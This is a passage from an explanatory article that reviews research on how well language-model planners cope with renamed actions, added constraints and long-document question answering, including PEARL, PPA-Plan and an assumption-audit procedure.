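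The totals also combine domains with very different results. The number of tasks DeepSeek-R1 solved fell from 19 to 3 in Blocksworld, but only from 38 to 34 in Spanner, where an agent collects spanners and uses them to tighten nuts. Gemini 3 Pro solved more Blocksworld tasks after the renaming, 39 instead of 35. Because each model attempted each task only once, chance may account for some of the smaller changes, including part of Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss of 14 tasks.

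Gemini 3.1 Pro did not beat the classical planners in every domain. It did especially well in domains with repetitive plans, such as Spanner, where it solved all 45 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 30. But in the rover domain it solved only 16 tasks, while the best classical planner solved 34.

Some evidence on newer models comes from a puzzle with few meaningful names to begin with. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) gave seven models 320 four-by-four boards of numbered tiles with one empty space, some of which also had blocked cells. The shortest solutions took 10 to 40 moves, and the models had to write out every move in one answer, without tools. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved every board in all three attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded about 84% of the time, and two smaller models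 succeeded less than two thirds of the time.

The three best models also solved all 80 harder boards, which needed 50 or 60 moves, but they often took more moves than necessary. Even on the easier boards, GPT-6 Astra found a shortest solution in only 27% of its attempts. Cheng and Ling didn't rename anything, and sliding puzzles are already familiar, so these results don't show how the newest models would perform on a renaming test. They do make it hard to argue that such models can plan only when the names of the actions suggest what to do.

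### What a drop in score proves

A model that does well on renamed tasks may still be recognising the domain rather than working purely from the rules. Corrêa and colleagues checked for this in Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning. The model consistently recognised four domains from their structure alone: Blocksworld, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Transport and Floortile (in which robots paint a pattern on a floor). It never identified the other four.

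If recognising the domain explained the planner's success, it should have lost far more tasks in the four domains it did not recognise than in the four it did. It lost seven in each group, going from 141 solved tasks to 134 in the unrecognised domains (losses of 4, 1, 1 and 1) and from 104 to 97 in the recognised ones. The two groups differ in difficulty, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives no sign that recognising the domain kept the score up.

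A large drop also has several possible explanations. One is that the planner was relying on names, which is often sensible. A planner that reads "unlock the door" should assume that it needs a key, even if nobody has said so. Relying on a name becomes a fault when the name conflicts with the stated rules and the planner follows the name.

Renaming also makes a task harder to read. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer chains of thought for the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. A model that reaches the limit has not necessarily failed to plan, so the test is worth repeating with a larger limit where possible. The same problem affects tests outside planning. Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, rewrote questions about logic, family relations, number series and directions in equivalent but less direct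 forms. Scores fell by an average of 47% for GPT-4o, 27% for GPT-5 and 22% for o4-mini. Some of the drop may come from the extra work of decoding the question.

Obadinma and Zhu tried to separate understanding the names in a task from planning with them. They used Blocksworld and two simple grid tasks, in which an agent has to reach an object or fetch a key and unlock a door. They replaced the names with random English words in one version, and in another with names from a small language model they had trained to make planners fail. They used a solver to confirm that every renamed task still had a solution.

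| Task and model | Original names | Random words | Names chosen to cause failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach an object, DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| Reach an object, o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Unlock a door, DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Unlock a door, o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| Blocksworld, o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% |

The last column shows a worst case rather than the likely effect of ordinary names, but it reveals that tests with random names can greatly underestimate how far a bad vocabulary can mislead a planner. On the object task, DeepSeek-R1 lost only three percentage points with random words, but 68 with names chosen to cause failure.

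Working step by step only partly protected against the name changes. With the worst names, a ReAct agent using DeepSeek-R1 still reached the object in 92% of attempts, but it unlocked the door in only 53%, down from 99% with the original names. In Blocksworld, its success rate fell from 64% to 16%.

Obadinma and Zhu then asked DeepSeek-R1 to guess the ordinary meaning of each misleading name from its role in the task. It recovered most of the meanings, and it planned well again when given the object task rewritten with its own translations. It had therefore failed on a task that it could interpret and solve in separate steps. Obadinma and Zhu suggest that models may struggle to do both at once. On this evidence, a model whose performance drops after renaming may still be able to plan, but it does not plan reliably from the rules when the names are unhelpful.

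### A small model that learned ten domains

Another way to test for surface cues is to train a model in some domains and test it in others. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on 40,000 solved planning tasks drawn equally from ten domains. The model's plans were valid for 82.9% of new tasks from those domains, but for none of the 500 tasks from two domains it had not trained on.

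The model's plans for the unfamiliar domains used correct PDDL syntax and rarely violated a precondition, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The model seems to have learned to take permitted actions in a new domain, but not to choose the ones that lead to the goal.

Belcamino and colleagues also trained a version on tasks with arbitrary names that changed from task to task. It produced valid plans for 71.4% of new tasks from the ten domains. In a third version, they kept the names but removed the time stamps and brackets from the plans, and the score was 72.2%. They conclude that the model was highly sensitive to the surface form of a task.

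Most of the loss from each change came from a single domain, which complicates that conclusion. The share of valid plans in Maintenance fell from 98% to zero with renaming. Without that domain, the average would have fallen only from 81% to 79%. In Blocksworld, the share fell from 90% to 4% with the simpler format. The original model's Blocksworld score also varied widely during training, from 96% after one pass through the data to 50% after two and 90% after three. Each version was trained only once, so some of these collapses might not happen again if the training were repeated.

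The renamed version also differs from the test by Corrêa and colleagues, whose models had learned from ordinary text and were given random strings only in the test. Belcamino and colleagues used arbitrary names in training as well, but their model could never learn what a particular name meant, because the same action had a different name each time. The result therefore combines the effects of removing the names' meaning and making them inconsistent.

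We can't infer from such a small model what larger ones can learn, and the experiment tested only two unfamiliar domains. But it does show that a planner can score high in familiar domains and still fail completely in others. Anyone who trains a planner on a company's workflows should therefore leave one workflow out of the training data and test the planner on it before trusting it with new ones.

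### Changing the task and keeping the names

The renaming test removes the meaning of the names but leaves the solution unchanged. The reverse test keeps the familiar names and changes the task slightly, so a planner that repeats a familiar solution will go wrong. Huang and colleagues did this by adding a single sentence to standard tasks. Their examples for the three-block task show how much one sentence can change.

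| What the sentence changes | Added sentence | New solution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | All three blocks are on the table | Pick up blue, stack it on red |
| Goal | All three blocks should end up on the table | Unstack red, put it down |
| Permitted actions | After moving red, the next move must be yellow | Unstack red, put it down, pick up yellow, put it down, pick up blue, stack it on red |
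| Permitted states | No stack may ever be more than one block high | None |

They tested models on 100 such tasks in Blocksworld and 100 in a domain where an agent has to find a coin in a house. The models included Gemini-3-Flash, several versions of DeepSeek and two Qwen models. The extra sentence lowered performance in every case and often halved it. Even the performance of Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest model, fell by around 30%. The models sometimes ignored the new sentence, broke the ordinary rules of the domain, or gave a plan for a task that had no solution.

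The effects of renaming and added constraints can also reinforce each other. Models that translated the task into PDDL for a classical planner handled renaming alone well, but their scores dropped by two thirds or more when the renamed tasks also had an extra constraint.

Adding a sentence, unlike renaming, can make the task harder. The rule about the yellow block lengthens the plan from four actions to six, so a planner might fail there for reasons unrelated to surface cues. The first two sentences in the table are better tests because they shorten the plan to two actions. If a planner answers the first with the usual four-step plan, it has very probably followed the familiar pattern, because that plan unstacks a red block that is already on the table. A useful test would include several changes like these, which make the task easier but the usual answer wrong.

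Another test leaves the task and the names unchanged but adds something irrelevant. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) gave models extra tools they did not need. GPT-5's score for writing a complete plan fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, while its score for choosing one step at a time fell only from 85.3% to 78.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 12 points on complete plans and one point on single steps. Planners that write everything in advance may be easier to distract. The scores do not show whether the extra tools had tempting names or whether a longer list gave the models more chances to choose badly.

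### The dispute over whether language models can plan

In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Cohn and Lipovetzky write that some critics think methods for improving a model's reasoning do not work for planning, while other researchers report strong results just from training models on plans. Results from the small model that Belcamino and colleagues trained could support either view, depending on whether it was tested on domains from its training.

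The sceptics had good evidence for the models they examined. A program that can solve a task but fails when the names in it change is not reliably reasoning from the rules, and GPT-4.1 still behaved like that. The sceptics were also right to demand independent checks, since a language model can write an invalid plan as fluently as a valid one.

Some early evidence also suggested that language models can plan. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* reports that a more elaborate prompting method let models outperform people on planning benchmarks without outside help. The strongest evidence comes from Corrêa and colleagues, who report 231 valid plans for new tasks written in random strings. That result would be hard to explain if language models could not plan at all, and they consider it largely settled that the models can.

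The remaining dispute is mostly about how reliable and efficient this planning is. A language model's plan is not guaranteed to be valid, and the model may fail to find a plan when one exists. Classical planners are still clearly better at finding the shortest plan, and they can often solve a task in seconds on one processor, whereas the largest language models need clusters of specialised chips. GPT-5 also solved a quarter fewer tasks without the names, which would matter a great deal to anyone using it with badly named tools.

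### Making a planner less dependent on names

The simplest remedy is to give tools and actions accurate names, but that is not always possible with old software or other companies' tools. Obadinma and Zhu's translation experiment suggests having the model first explain what each action does and then plan in those terms. But the explanation has to be right, and the models were somewhat worse at recovering the meanings in Blocksworld than in the simpler task.

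To test whether an agent chooses tools by name rather than by description, a developer could swap the names of two tools while leaving their descriptions correct. If the agent then calls the wrong tool, it is choosing by name. The test should run in a copy of the system where a wrong call does no harm.

Training the planner differently may not be enough. Belcamino and colleagues rewarded their model whenever a validator accepted its plan, whether or not the wording matched a sample solution. After half as much training, about 80% of its plans in the familiar domains were valid, but it still solved no problems in the two unfamiliar ones.

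Another approach is to have the model write one program that solves every task in a domain, instead of planning each task separately. In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (Stein, Hodel and colleagues, 2025), the model first writes a strategy in pseudocode, a mixture of ordinary language and programming. It then uses the strategy to solve a few sample tasks, and a validator checks the resulting plans. If a plan fails, the model looks for the fault in the strategy and corrects it before turning the strategy into a program.

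With DeepSeek-V3.2, the programs solved an average of 82% of the test tasks across 17 domains. In 14 domains, at least one of three runs produced a program that solved every test task. The method also did well in domains that Stein and colleagues had disguised so that they would not match anything in the training data. A correct program applies the same rules to every task, whatever the objects are called. But the method needs a formal description of the domain and sample tasks, and a program that solves those samples can still fail on a case they did not include.

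## Plans for answering questions about long documents

Answering a question about a long document has no formal rules, so a validator cannot check the plan for it. Testers can still check whether an agent depends on wording by asking questions that share hardly any words with the evidence. They can also compare agents that write a plan first with models that read the document and answer directly.

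### Why long documents invite bad plans

The evidence for an answer is often scattered across many passages or several documents. *You don't need long context* (2026) describes Loong, a current test whose questions typically depend on several complete financial reports, legal cases or academic papers. *HMARS* (2026) uses 195 questions about documents of 20,000 to 120,000 tokens, and each question requires 8.6 separate passages on average. These questions are harder than usual because the set includes only those for which an ordinary search found at most half of the required passages.

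The planner may have to plan how to answer a question about a long document without having the document in its prompt. Leaving the document out saves tokens and makes room for worked examples, but the planner then has to guess the document's layout and vocabulary.

A search can also look like progress to an executor when it has found only part of the evidence, because one relevant passage gives no sign that others are missing. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, measured how often searches found only part of the evidence, using 609 news articles and questions that needed two to four facts from different articles. Their search program ranked passages by how close they were in meaning to the question. The top ten passages contained at least one necessary fact for 82% of the questions, but all the necessary facts for only 19%.

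Strong models have this problem too. On a sample of 50 questions, GPT-5 got 60% right from the top ten passages and 86% right when given all the necessary articles in full, mixed with 20 irrelevant ones. The second test guaranteed that the evidence was present, so the gap shows how much an incomplete search lowers accuracy, but it doesn't show that reading everything is always better than searching.

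Searching for exact words, as in the lighthouse example, can also lead to wrong answers. In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026), three models scored lower with passages from a keyword search than with the full text, although the margins of error overlapped. *Rethinking Retrieval in the Long-Context Era* (2026) gives one example where relying on keywords failed and another where adding them helped. In the first, a model answered "Jupiter" in all three attempts with keyword search alone, but correctly answered "the Sun" each time with a combined search. In the second, a question about the source of a set of hashtags, a search by meaning found none of the evidence until the researchers added keywords. Keyword searches are therefore worth including in a plan, as long as later steps don't depend on their results being complete.

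### Taking away the shared words

*NoLiMa* (2025) argues that many tests of long-document reading are too easy because the question repeats words from the passage that answers it. Its test hides one sentence in a long text and asks about it in different words. For example, the hidden sentence mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years. A direct question asks which character cannot eat fish-based meals. An indirect question asks who cannot eat brandade, so the model also has to know that brandade contains fish. A keyword search for "fish" or "brandade" would miss the hidden sentence.

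Small models do badly on this test. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% on texts of 4,000 tokens and 17.2% on texts of 32,000. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a different question-answering test, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell only from 86.4% to 77.0% over the same lengths, so length alone doesn't explain the low scores.

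Banerjee and colleagues gave a version of the test to larger models, with texts of up to a million characters (very roughly 250,000 tokens). The table shows how many of 16 cases each model got right when it had to give only the answer.

| Model | Direct question, 10,000 characters | Direct question, 1 million | Indirect question, 10,000 characters | Indirect question, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
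| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 16 | 11 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 14 | 16 | 12 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 | 8 | 10 | 4 |

GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, made one mistake in these 64 cases. Gemini 3 Flash always answered the direct question correctly, even in the longest text, so when it got the indirect question wrong, it had probably found the sentence but failed to connect the dish with fish. GLM-5.2 had trouble with both questions in the longest text.

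Some of these errors may come from answering too quickly. Banerjee and colleagues also compared two prompts, one that let the model reason briefly and one that asked for an answer and the supporting line numbers. On indirect questions, every model did better with the reasoning prompt, by 5.9 percentage points for GPT-5 and 42.3 for GLM-5.2.

A strong model can still fail if it depends on a weaker search program. To guarantee finding the hidden sentence in a million characters of text, the search by meaning had to return 96 passages for the direct questions and 890, out of 5,730, for the indirect ones. When Banerjee and colleagues removed the word "he" by changing "he has been vegan" to "being vegan", the program rated the sentence as slightly closer to the question for most of the character names they tried.

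*MWE-ECL* (2026) tests models on cases in which nearby words suggest one answer and a distant passage supports another. Models sometimes followed the nearby words even when they could retrieve the distant passage.

A developer can run a simple version of the test on any agent that answers questions about documents. The developer takes some questions the agent gets right, replaces the main nouns with descriptions, and checks that the document still supports the same answers. If the agent now gets them wrong, the developer can compare the search terms in the two plans. In the lighthouse example, asking about "the building on the headland with the lamp" would show whether the agent could find Mara's visits without the word "lighthouse".

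### How PEARL plans without reading

*PEARL* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first plan-and-execute systems for long documents. It ran on GPT-4, which could then accept only about 8,000 tokens.

The system first needs a list of actions. To build this list, Sun and colleagues showed GPT-4 many practice questions and had it propose actions that would help answer them, such as finding an event or comparing two characters. GPT-4 proposed 407 actions and then merged them into 81. The planner receives this list and the question, but not the document. It writes each step in the form `output = ACTION(arguments)`. An argument can be the document (written as `CTX`), a piece of text, or the output of an earlier step.

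For the question "Why does Simon look for a bottle of aspirin?", the plan looks like this in simplified form:

1. `aspirin_event = FIND_EVENT(CTX, "Simon looks for aspirin")`
2. `aspirin_reason = FIND_BEHAVIOR_REASON(CTX, aspirin_event)`

The executor reads the whole story for each step. In step 1, it writes a short description of the event and stores it as `aspirin_event`. The software pastes that description into the prompt for step 2, where the executor finds the reason for the event, which is a hangover. If step 1 had described the wrong event, step 2 would have explained that event instead, because nothing checks the description between the steps.

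Sun and colleagues tested PEARL on 1,000 questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. PEARL had to answer in its own words, and GPT-4 then matched each answer to one of the options. On questions that people had rated as needing a large part of the text, PEARL scored 70.9%, compared with 64.3% for GPT-4 without a plan and 65.9% for GPT-4 when told to think step by step. On the other questions, PEARL scored 77.8%, slightly below GPT-4's 79.1% without a plan.

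Part of the benefit came from having a plan at all. When GPT-4 saw the plan but answered without carrying it out, it scored 67.3% on the harder questions. The list of actions also mattered. When one general action replaced the 81, the score fell to 64%, about the same as with no plan.

Plans helped most with questions about reasons, people and exceptions. In one story, a character appears to have six wives. GPT-4 alone listed all six, but PEARL took account of a later passage explaining that most of his memories of these wives came from the donors of his brain tissue. On the 49 questions about numbers, however, PEARL scored 67% and GPT-4 alone scored 78%. The sample is small, but it gives no reason to think that this kind of plan helps with counting.

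Sun and colleagues read 40 of PEARL's wrong answers and attributed 7 to the plan and 22 to its execution. The rest came from errors in matching answers to options or from questions that made sense only with the options. One faulty plan, for a question about how a story's tone changes, compared the beginning with the end and missed every change in between. In one execution error, the plan for counting the adults who speak was reasonable, but the executor found three instead of two.

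People who reviewed the plans judged more than 97% of them correct, but they had not read the stories, so they could not have spotted a plan that relied on something that wasn't in the story. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates the figure.

### PPA-Plan: warnings before the plan

In *PPA-Plan*, Kim, Kim and Park (2026) argue that PEARL's plans often follow surface cues and contain unsupported assumptions. They give two examples from QuALITY, both with GPT-4o-mini. In the first, a question about how many times something happened, PEARL matched keywords and ignored who had performed each action, much as the agent in the lighthouse example counted the brother's visits. In the second, a question about a murder, PEARL invented a motive that the document didn't support. Kim and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common it is.

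Because models tend to resist revising a plan once they have written it, PPA-Plan tries to prevent the mistakes beforehand. It has three parts, each of which is a prompt to the same model:

1. The pitfall predictor reads the question, without the document, and writes up to three warnings about assumptions that could lead to a wrong answer. Its instructions tell it to name the traps and leave the solutions to the planner.
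2. The planner receives the question, the warnings and PEARL's list of actions. It first writes a short strategy for avoiding the pitfalls, and then the plan. Kim and colleagues added the strategy because models that receive only prohibitions often ignore them or don't know what to do instead.
3. The corrector repairs plans that the software cannot run, for example because a step uses an undefined name or the wrong number of arguments. It receives the error message and the warnings, and has up to seven attempts.

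One of the worked examples in the prompts is the question "How many times has Critten been a Nilly?" The warning is that the text may not state a total. The strategy is therefore to collect every occasion first and then count them:

1. `all_nilly = FIND_ALL_ISSUES(CTX, "Critten been a Nilly")`
2. `num_nilly = COUNT_X(CTX, all_nilly)`

Unlike a PDDL validator, the corrector runs only when a plan has the wrong format, so a well-formed plan that rests on a false assumption goes straight to the executor.

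### What the warnings achieved

Kim and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 questions each from QuALITY, LongReason and ConditionalQA, and 900 from Qasper. LongReason consists of reasoning problems expanded into texts of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. The ConditionalQA questions have yes-or-no answers that can depend on conditions in the document, and the Qasper questions are about research papers on language processing. The three models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, were already old and fairly small.

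The table gives the average accuracy on the first three sets. Qasper has no answer options, so Kim and colleagues scored it in other ways.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 71.4% | 68.5% | 71.3% |
| Chain of thought | 74.5% | 68.7% | 72.8% |
| PEARL | 70.8% | 68.1% | 71.4% |
| PPA-Plan | 74.1% | 72.6% | 77.1% |

PPA-Plan did better than PEARL with all three models. With Llama and Qwen, it also scored about four points higher than chain of thought, in which the model reads the document and reasons step by step, but it scored no higher with GPT-4o-mini. PEARL did no better than answering directly with any of the three models, so its advantage with GPT-4 did not carry over.

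The gain over PEARL came mostly from LongReason, where PPA-Plan was 11 to 12 points ahead with each model. On ConditionalQA, PPA-Plan was four points behind PEARL with GPT-4o-mini and one point behind with Llama.

The lead on LongReason also depended on how the answers were marked. Kim and colleagues had Qwen's answers to 200 of the questions marked again. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, PPA-Plan led PEARL by 60.5% to 54.5%. With GPT-4o as the judge and a differently worded instruction, both methods scored 69.0%.

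### Why the entailment score looks better

PPA-Plan's advantage looks much larger on another measure, the entailment score, which is a small language model's estimate of the probability that the system's output implies the correct answer. With GPT-4o-mini, PPA-Plan scored 55.8 and chain of thought 42.0, although chain of thought was slightly more accurate. Kim and colleagues interpret the higher entailment score as a sign of better reasoning.

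The warnings can't explain most of the difference, because PEARL has no warnings and scored 53.6. With Llama, chain of thought scored 30.6, PEARL 68.9 and PPA-Plan 70.0. The difference more likely comes from the text given to the scoring model. For chain of thought, that text was the entire line of reasoning, including any possibilities raised and then rejected. For PEARL and PPA-Plan, it was the results of the steps, which are more likely to state a finding outright.

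A further experiment confirms that the score is sensitive to wording. Kim and colleagues took 200 ConditionalQA questions and reduced the answers to their main conclusions. About 57% of PPA-Plan's low-scoring answers then scored high, and about 48% of its high-scoring answers no longer did. Accuracy is therefore the better guide to whether the plans improved.

### Better logic or plans that run

Many of PEARL's plans never ran because the software could not read them. With GPT-4o-mini, PPA-Plan reduced the rate of these failures from 45.9% to 1.0% of questions on Qasper and from 34.3% to 6.7% on LongReason. With Llama, the rate on LongReason was still 35.1% after correction. The accuracy figures above exclude these failures because those figures cover only questions that every method completed.

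Kim and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to see what each contributed, and tested each version on all the LongReason questions. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini. The last column is the first figure divided by the second, which assumes that a plan that doesn't run never produces a correct answer.

| System | Correct answers | Plans that ran | Correct answers among plans that ran |
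|---|---|---|---|
| Plain planner | 37.7% | about 66% | about 57% |
| Plain planner with warnings | 53.1% | 79.7% | about 67% |
| Warnings and strategy, without the new corrector | 47.5% | 74.3% | about 64% |
| Full system | 60.9% | 93.3% | about 65% |

Kim and colleagues don't report how often the plain planner's plans ran without warnings. The 66% is PEARL's rate on the same questions. The plain planner's rate should be close because it uses PEARL's prompts.

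Adding the warnings raised accuracy by 15.4 points. By this calculation, about half of that gain came from more plans running and half from better answers by the plans that ran. The rise from 53.1% to 60.9% came entirely from more plans running. The strategy step lowered accuracy until the corrector was added to repair its more complicated plans.

At least two thirds of the overall gain, from 37.7% to 60.9%, came from more plans running at all. For Qwen, the same calculation gives roughly half. These estimates are rough because the plans that ran in each version did not all answer the same questions. But LongReason results also improved on the questions that every method completed, so the warnings seem to have made some plans better as well as more likely to run.

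It is less clear whether the better plans had better logic. With Qwen, the average LongReason plan grew from 4.5 to 5.7 steps. Steps that infer or summarise became more common, and steps that look up a character became rarer. Kim and colleagues see this change as a move away from keyword search. But longer plans also give the executor more chances to read the document, which could improve the answers by itself.

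The corrector would help a stronger planner less. When Sun and colleagues ran PEARL on GPT-4, only 4 of about 1,000 plans remained unreadable after correction. With GPT-4o-mini, the failure rate on QuALITY was 27.4%.

### When the warnings are wrong

The pitfall predictor writes its warnings without access to the document, so some of them concern problems that the document doesn't have. Kim and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge 300 warnings that Qwen had written for 100 LongReason questions. It classed 31.9% as ungrounded, meaning that nothing in the text supported them, and 21.9% as harmful, meaning that they pointed away from the correct reasoning. A warning could be both. Most of the invalid warnings involved what Kim and colleagues call structural hallucination, and almost half involved overthinking.

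Accuracy was 64.6% with invalid warnings and 71.2% with valid ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that the system copes fairly well with invalid warnings. That may be true, but with only 100 questions, the difference could partly be due to chance, and the questions that received invalid warnings may have been harder. A better test would run the same questions with the invalid warnings removed.

Running the plans is also slow. PEARL processed 4.4 times as many prompt tokens as GPT-4 did without a plan, because the executor rereads the document at every step. Kim and colleagues report that PPA-Plan used fewer tokens than PEARL, about 7,300 per question compared with 8,200. But the documents in that test were about 16,000 tokens long, so these totals are too small to include even one reading and probably cover only the planning.

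### The lighthouse question with warnings

For the question "How often did Mara visit the lighthouse before the fire?", a good pitfall predictor might write these three warnings:

- The story may not call the building a lighthouse every time.
- Other people may visit it too.
- The story may not give dates.

The third closely resembles one of Kim and colleagues' own examples, in which a warning about missing dates leads the planner to work out the order of events from context. A planner that followed all three warnings could write:

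1. `visits = FIND_ALL_ISSUES(CTX, "Mara visits the lighthouse, whatever the story calls it")`
2. `fire = FIND_EVENT(CTX, "the fire")`
3. `earlier = SELECT_EARLIER(CTX, visits, fire)`
4. `total = COUNT_X(CTX, earlier)`

The planner would have to define `SELECT_EARLIER` itself, as an action that uses the order of events in the story. If the executor reads the whole story at each step, it has a good chance of recognising the tower as the lighthouse, keeping only Mara's two visits and answering 2.

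The warnings would help less in the original example, where the agent could use only a keyword search. The first warning is that "lighthouse" may not be enough, but the word "tower" appears only in the story. The planner could guess likely synonyms, or search for "Mara" and read every passage returned. Either would probably work here, but searching for "Mara" could return most of a long story.

The predictor could also have used its three warnings on less useful points. For instance, it might have included a warning that there could be several fires and left out the one about other visitors. The planner would then have added a step to identify the right fire, but might still have counted the brother's visits.

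### Whether frontier models still need a separate plan

The available evidence suggests that a strong model gains little from a separate plan when it can read the whole document. GPT-4o-mini did as well with chain of thought as with PPA-Plan, and GPT-5 made almost no mistakes on the questions without shared words. Current models are stronger still, and they usually reason before answering anyway. Neither of the main studies settles the question, though, because Kim and colleagues didn't test any frontier models, and Banerjee and colleagues tested several recent ones but didn't give them a separate plan.

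They still don't answer every such question correctly. Banerjee and colleagues also adapted Qasper so that each question came with eleven papers and identified the right one only by an author's name or a few words of its title. On the 38 questions that had an answer, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.70 out of 1 with the full papers and GPT-5.5 scored 0.67. With the best search method, they scored 0.57 and 0.54.

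Improving the search may therefore help more than improving the plan. In a harder version with about 281 papers, Banerjee and colleagues added each paper's title to its passages before indexing them. The share of questions for which the top ten passages contained all the evidence rose from 43.5% to 61.0%, and all five models they tested gave better answers.

A separate plan makes more sense when the documents are too long to read in full, because answering then requires deciding what to search for and when to stop. Even so, it is worth running the same questions without the planner first, since PEARL's plans did not change the average accuracy of three of the models tested.

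## Finding the assumptions a plan makes without support

PPA-Plan's warnings are guesses about assumptions a planner might wrongly make. Once a plan exists, a person or a second model can go through it step by step and list what it actually relies on. This can expose faults that rewording the task would not, because a planner may interpret a request correctly and still produce a plan that relies on a file that doesn't exist.

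### The assumption audit

The following procedure works on any written plan, either before the run or after a failure:

1. For each step, list everything that must be true for the step to do its job. A PDDL description already contains much of this list in the form of preconditions. For an ordinary request, somebody has to write it.
2. Mark each item as stated (the task gives it), observed (a document or tool result shows it), inferred (it follows from stated or observed facts) or assumed (nothing supports it).
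3. For each inferred item, name the facts it follows from. If there are none, change the mark to assumed.
4. For each observed item, check whether anything could have changed it since.
5. Deal with each assumed item by looking it up, asking the user, changing the plan so that the item no longer matters, or knowingly accepting the risk.

The original plan for the lighthouse question does badly:

| Step | What must be true | Status before the run |
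|---|---|---|
| Search for "lighthouse" | The story always calls the building a lighthouse | Assumed |
| List the visits | All the visits found are Mara's | Assumed |
| Find the date of the fire | There was a fire | Stated |
| Find the date of the fire | The story dates the fire | Assumed |
| Count the earlier visits | The story dates every visit | Assumed |

A stated item can still be false. For example, a question about a document may include the false premise that a fire occurred.

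It helps to sort the assumed items by subject, because this shows where to look for an answer.

| Subject | Example | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Walking past the lighthouse does not count as a visit | The user |
| The inputs | The story always uses the word "lighthouse" | The document, file or tool |
| The current state | The agent knows all the dates when it starts counting | A check just before the step |
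| Whether the goal can be reached | The story makes clear which visits came before the fire | A thorough search, after which the agent may have to report that there is no answer |

Assumptions that look safe one at a time can be risky together. If a plan depends on five independent assumptions and each is 90% likely to hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. For all five to be 90% likely to hold, each would have to be about 98% likely. Confirming one of the five raises the chance from 59% to 66%.

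Real assumptions are often connected. The plan's chance of success would be 90% if the five assumptions always held or failed together, but only 50% if no two ever failed together.

### Acting without checking the current state

An agent with tools can often check the current state with very little effort. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, tested whether agents do so. Their 50 tasks came from five domains: Blocksworld, carrying balls between rooms, delivering packages by truck and plane, assigning network traffic to servers, and finding suitable beds for hospital patients. The models read each task in ordinary language, and a validator checked every action against a hidden PDDL description of the task.

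When planning in advance, each model read the task and returned either a complete plan or a statement that the task was impossible. When acting, it used some tools to view the task, the rules or the current state, and others to change the state. A run ended immediately if the model tried an action whose preconditions did not hold. The 1,800 runs covered four models, six ways of prompting for a plan and three agent designs.

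The table shows the share of the 40 solvable tasks that each model solved. No other agent design did better than ReAct with any of the models.

| Model | Plan in advance, simple prompt | Plan in advance, best prompt | Acting, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |

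Acting should never have been harder than planning in advance. Four tool calls could give an agent everything the advance planner knew: an overview of the task, a list of the objects, the rules and the current state. The agent could then write the same plan, carry it out one action at a time and submit the result. Nothing in these domains changed unless the agent changed it, so a valid plan would have worked when carried out. The limit on tool calls was also high enough, since a task that needed at least 10 actions allowed 30 calls and this method would use 15. The lower scores must therefore come from how the agent was set up, what it chose to look at or when it committed to an action, rather than from the environment.

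The agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised checking when unsure. In 58% of the runs with at least one action, the agent never checked the state. Of the failed runs on solvable tasks, 84% ended with an action whose preconditions did not hold.

But the lack of checks cannot fully explain why acting step by step went worse than planning in advance, because the advance planners never checked anything either. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the more likely cause is that the agents committed to each action before they had a complete plan, relying on beliefs they had not tested.

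Adding a critic did not help. The critic was a second call to the same model, which reviewed each action before the agent took it. It saw only the history the agent had seen and could not check the state itself. Impossible actions ended 66% of runs with the critic and 67% without it. A validator that blocks such actions would be more reliable where a formal description exists.

These figures are weak evidence about current models. The GPT-4o versions date from mid-2024, and none of the four models was trained for long reasoning. In the larger test by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than GPT-4.1, which is similar to GPT-4o but slightly newer. Otani and colleagues also found no general disadvantage to working step by step with newer models. The test for this fault is still useful because a developer can run it on any agent's logs. The developer counts how many of the actions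 that depend on the current state come after a fresh check of that state.

### Tasks that cannot be done

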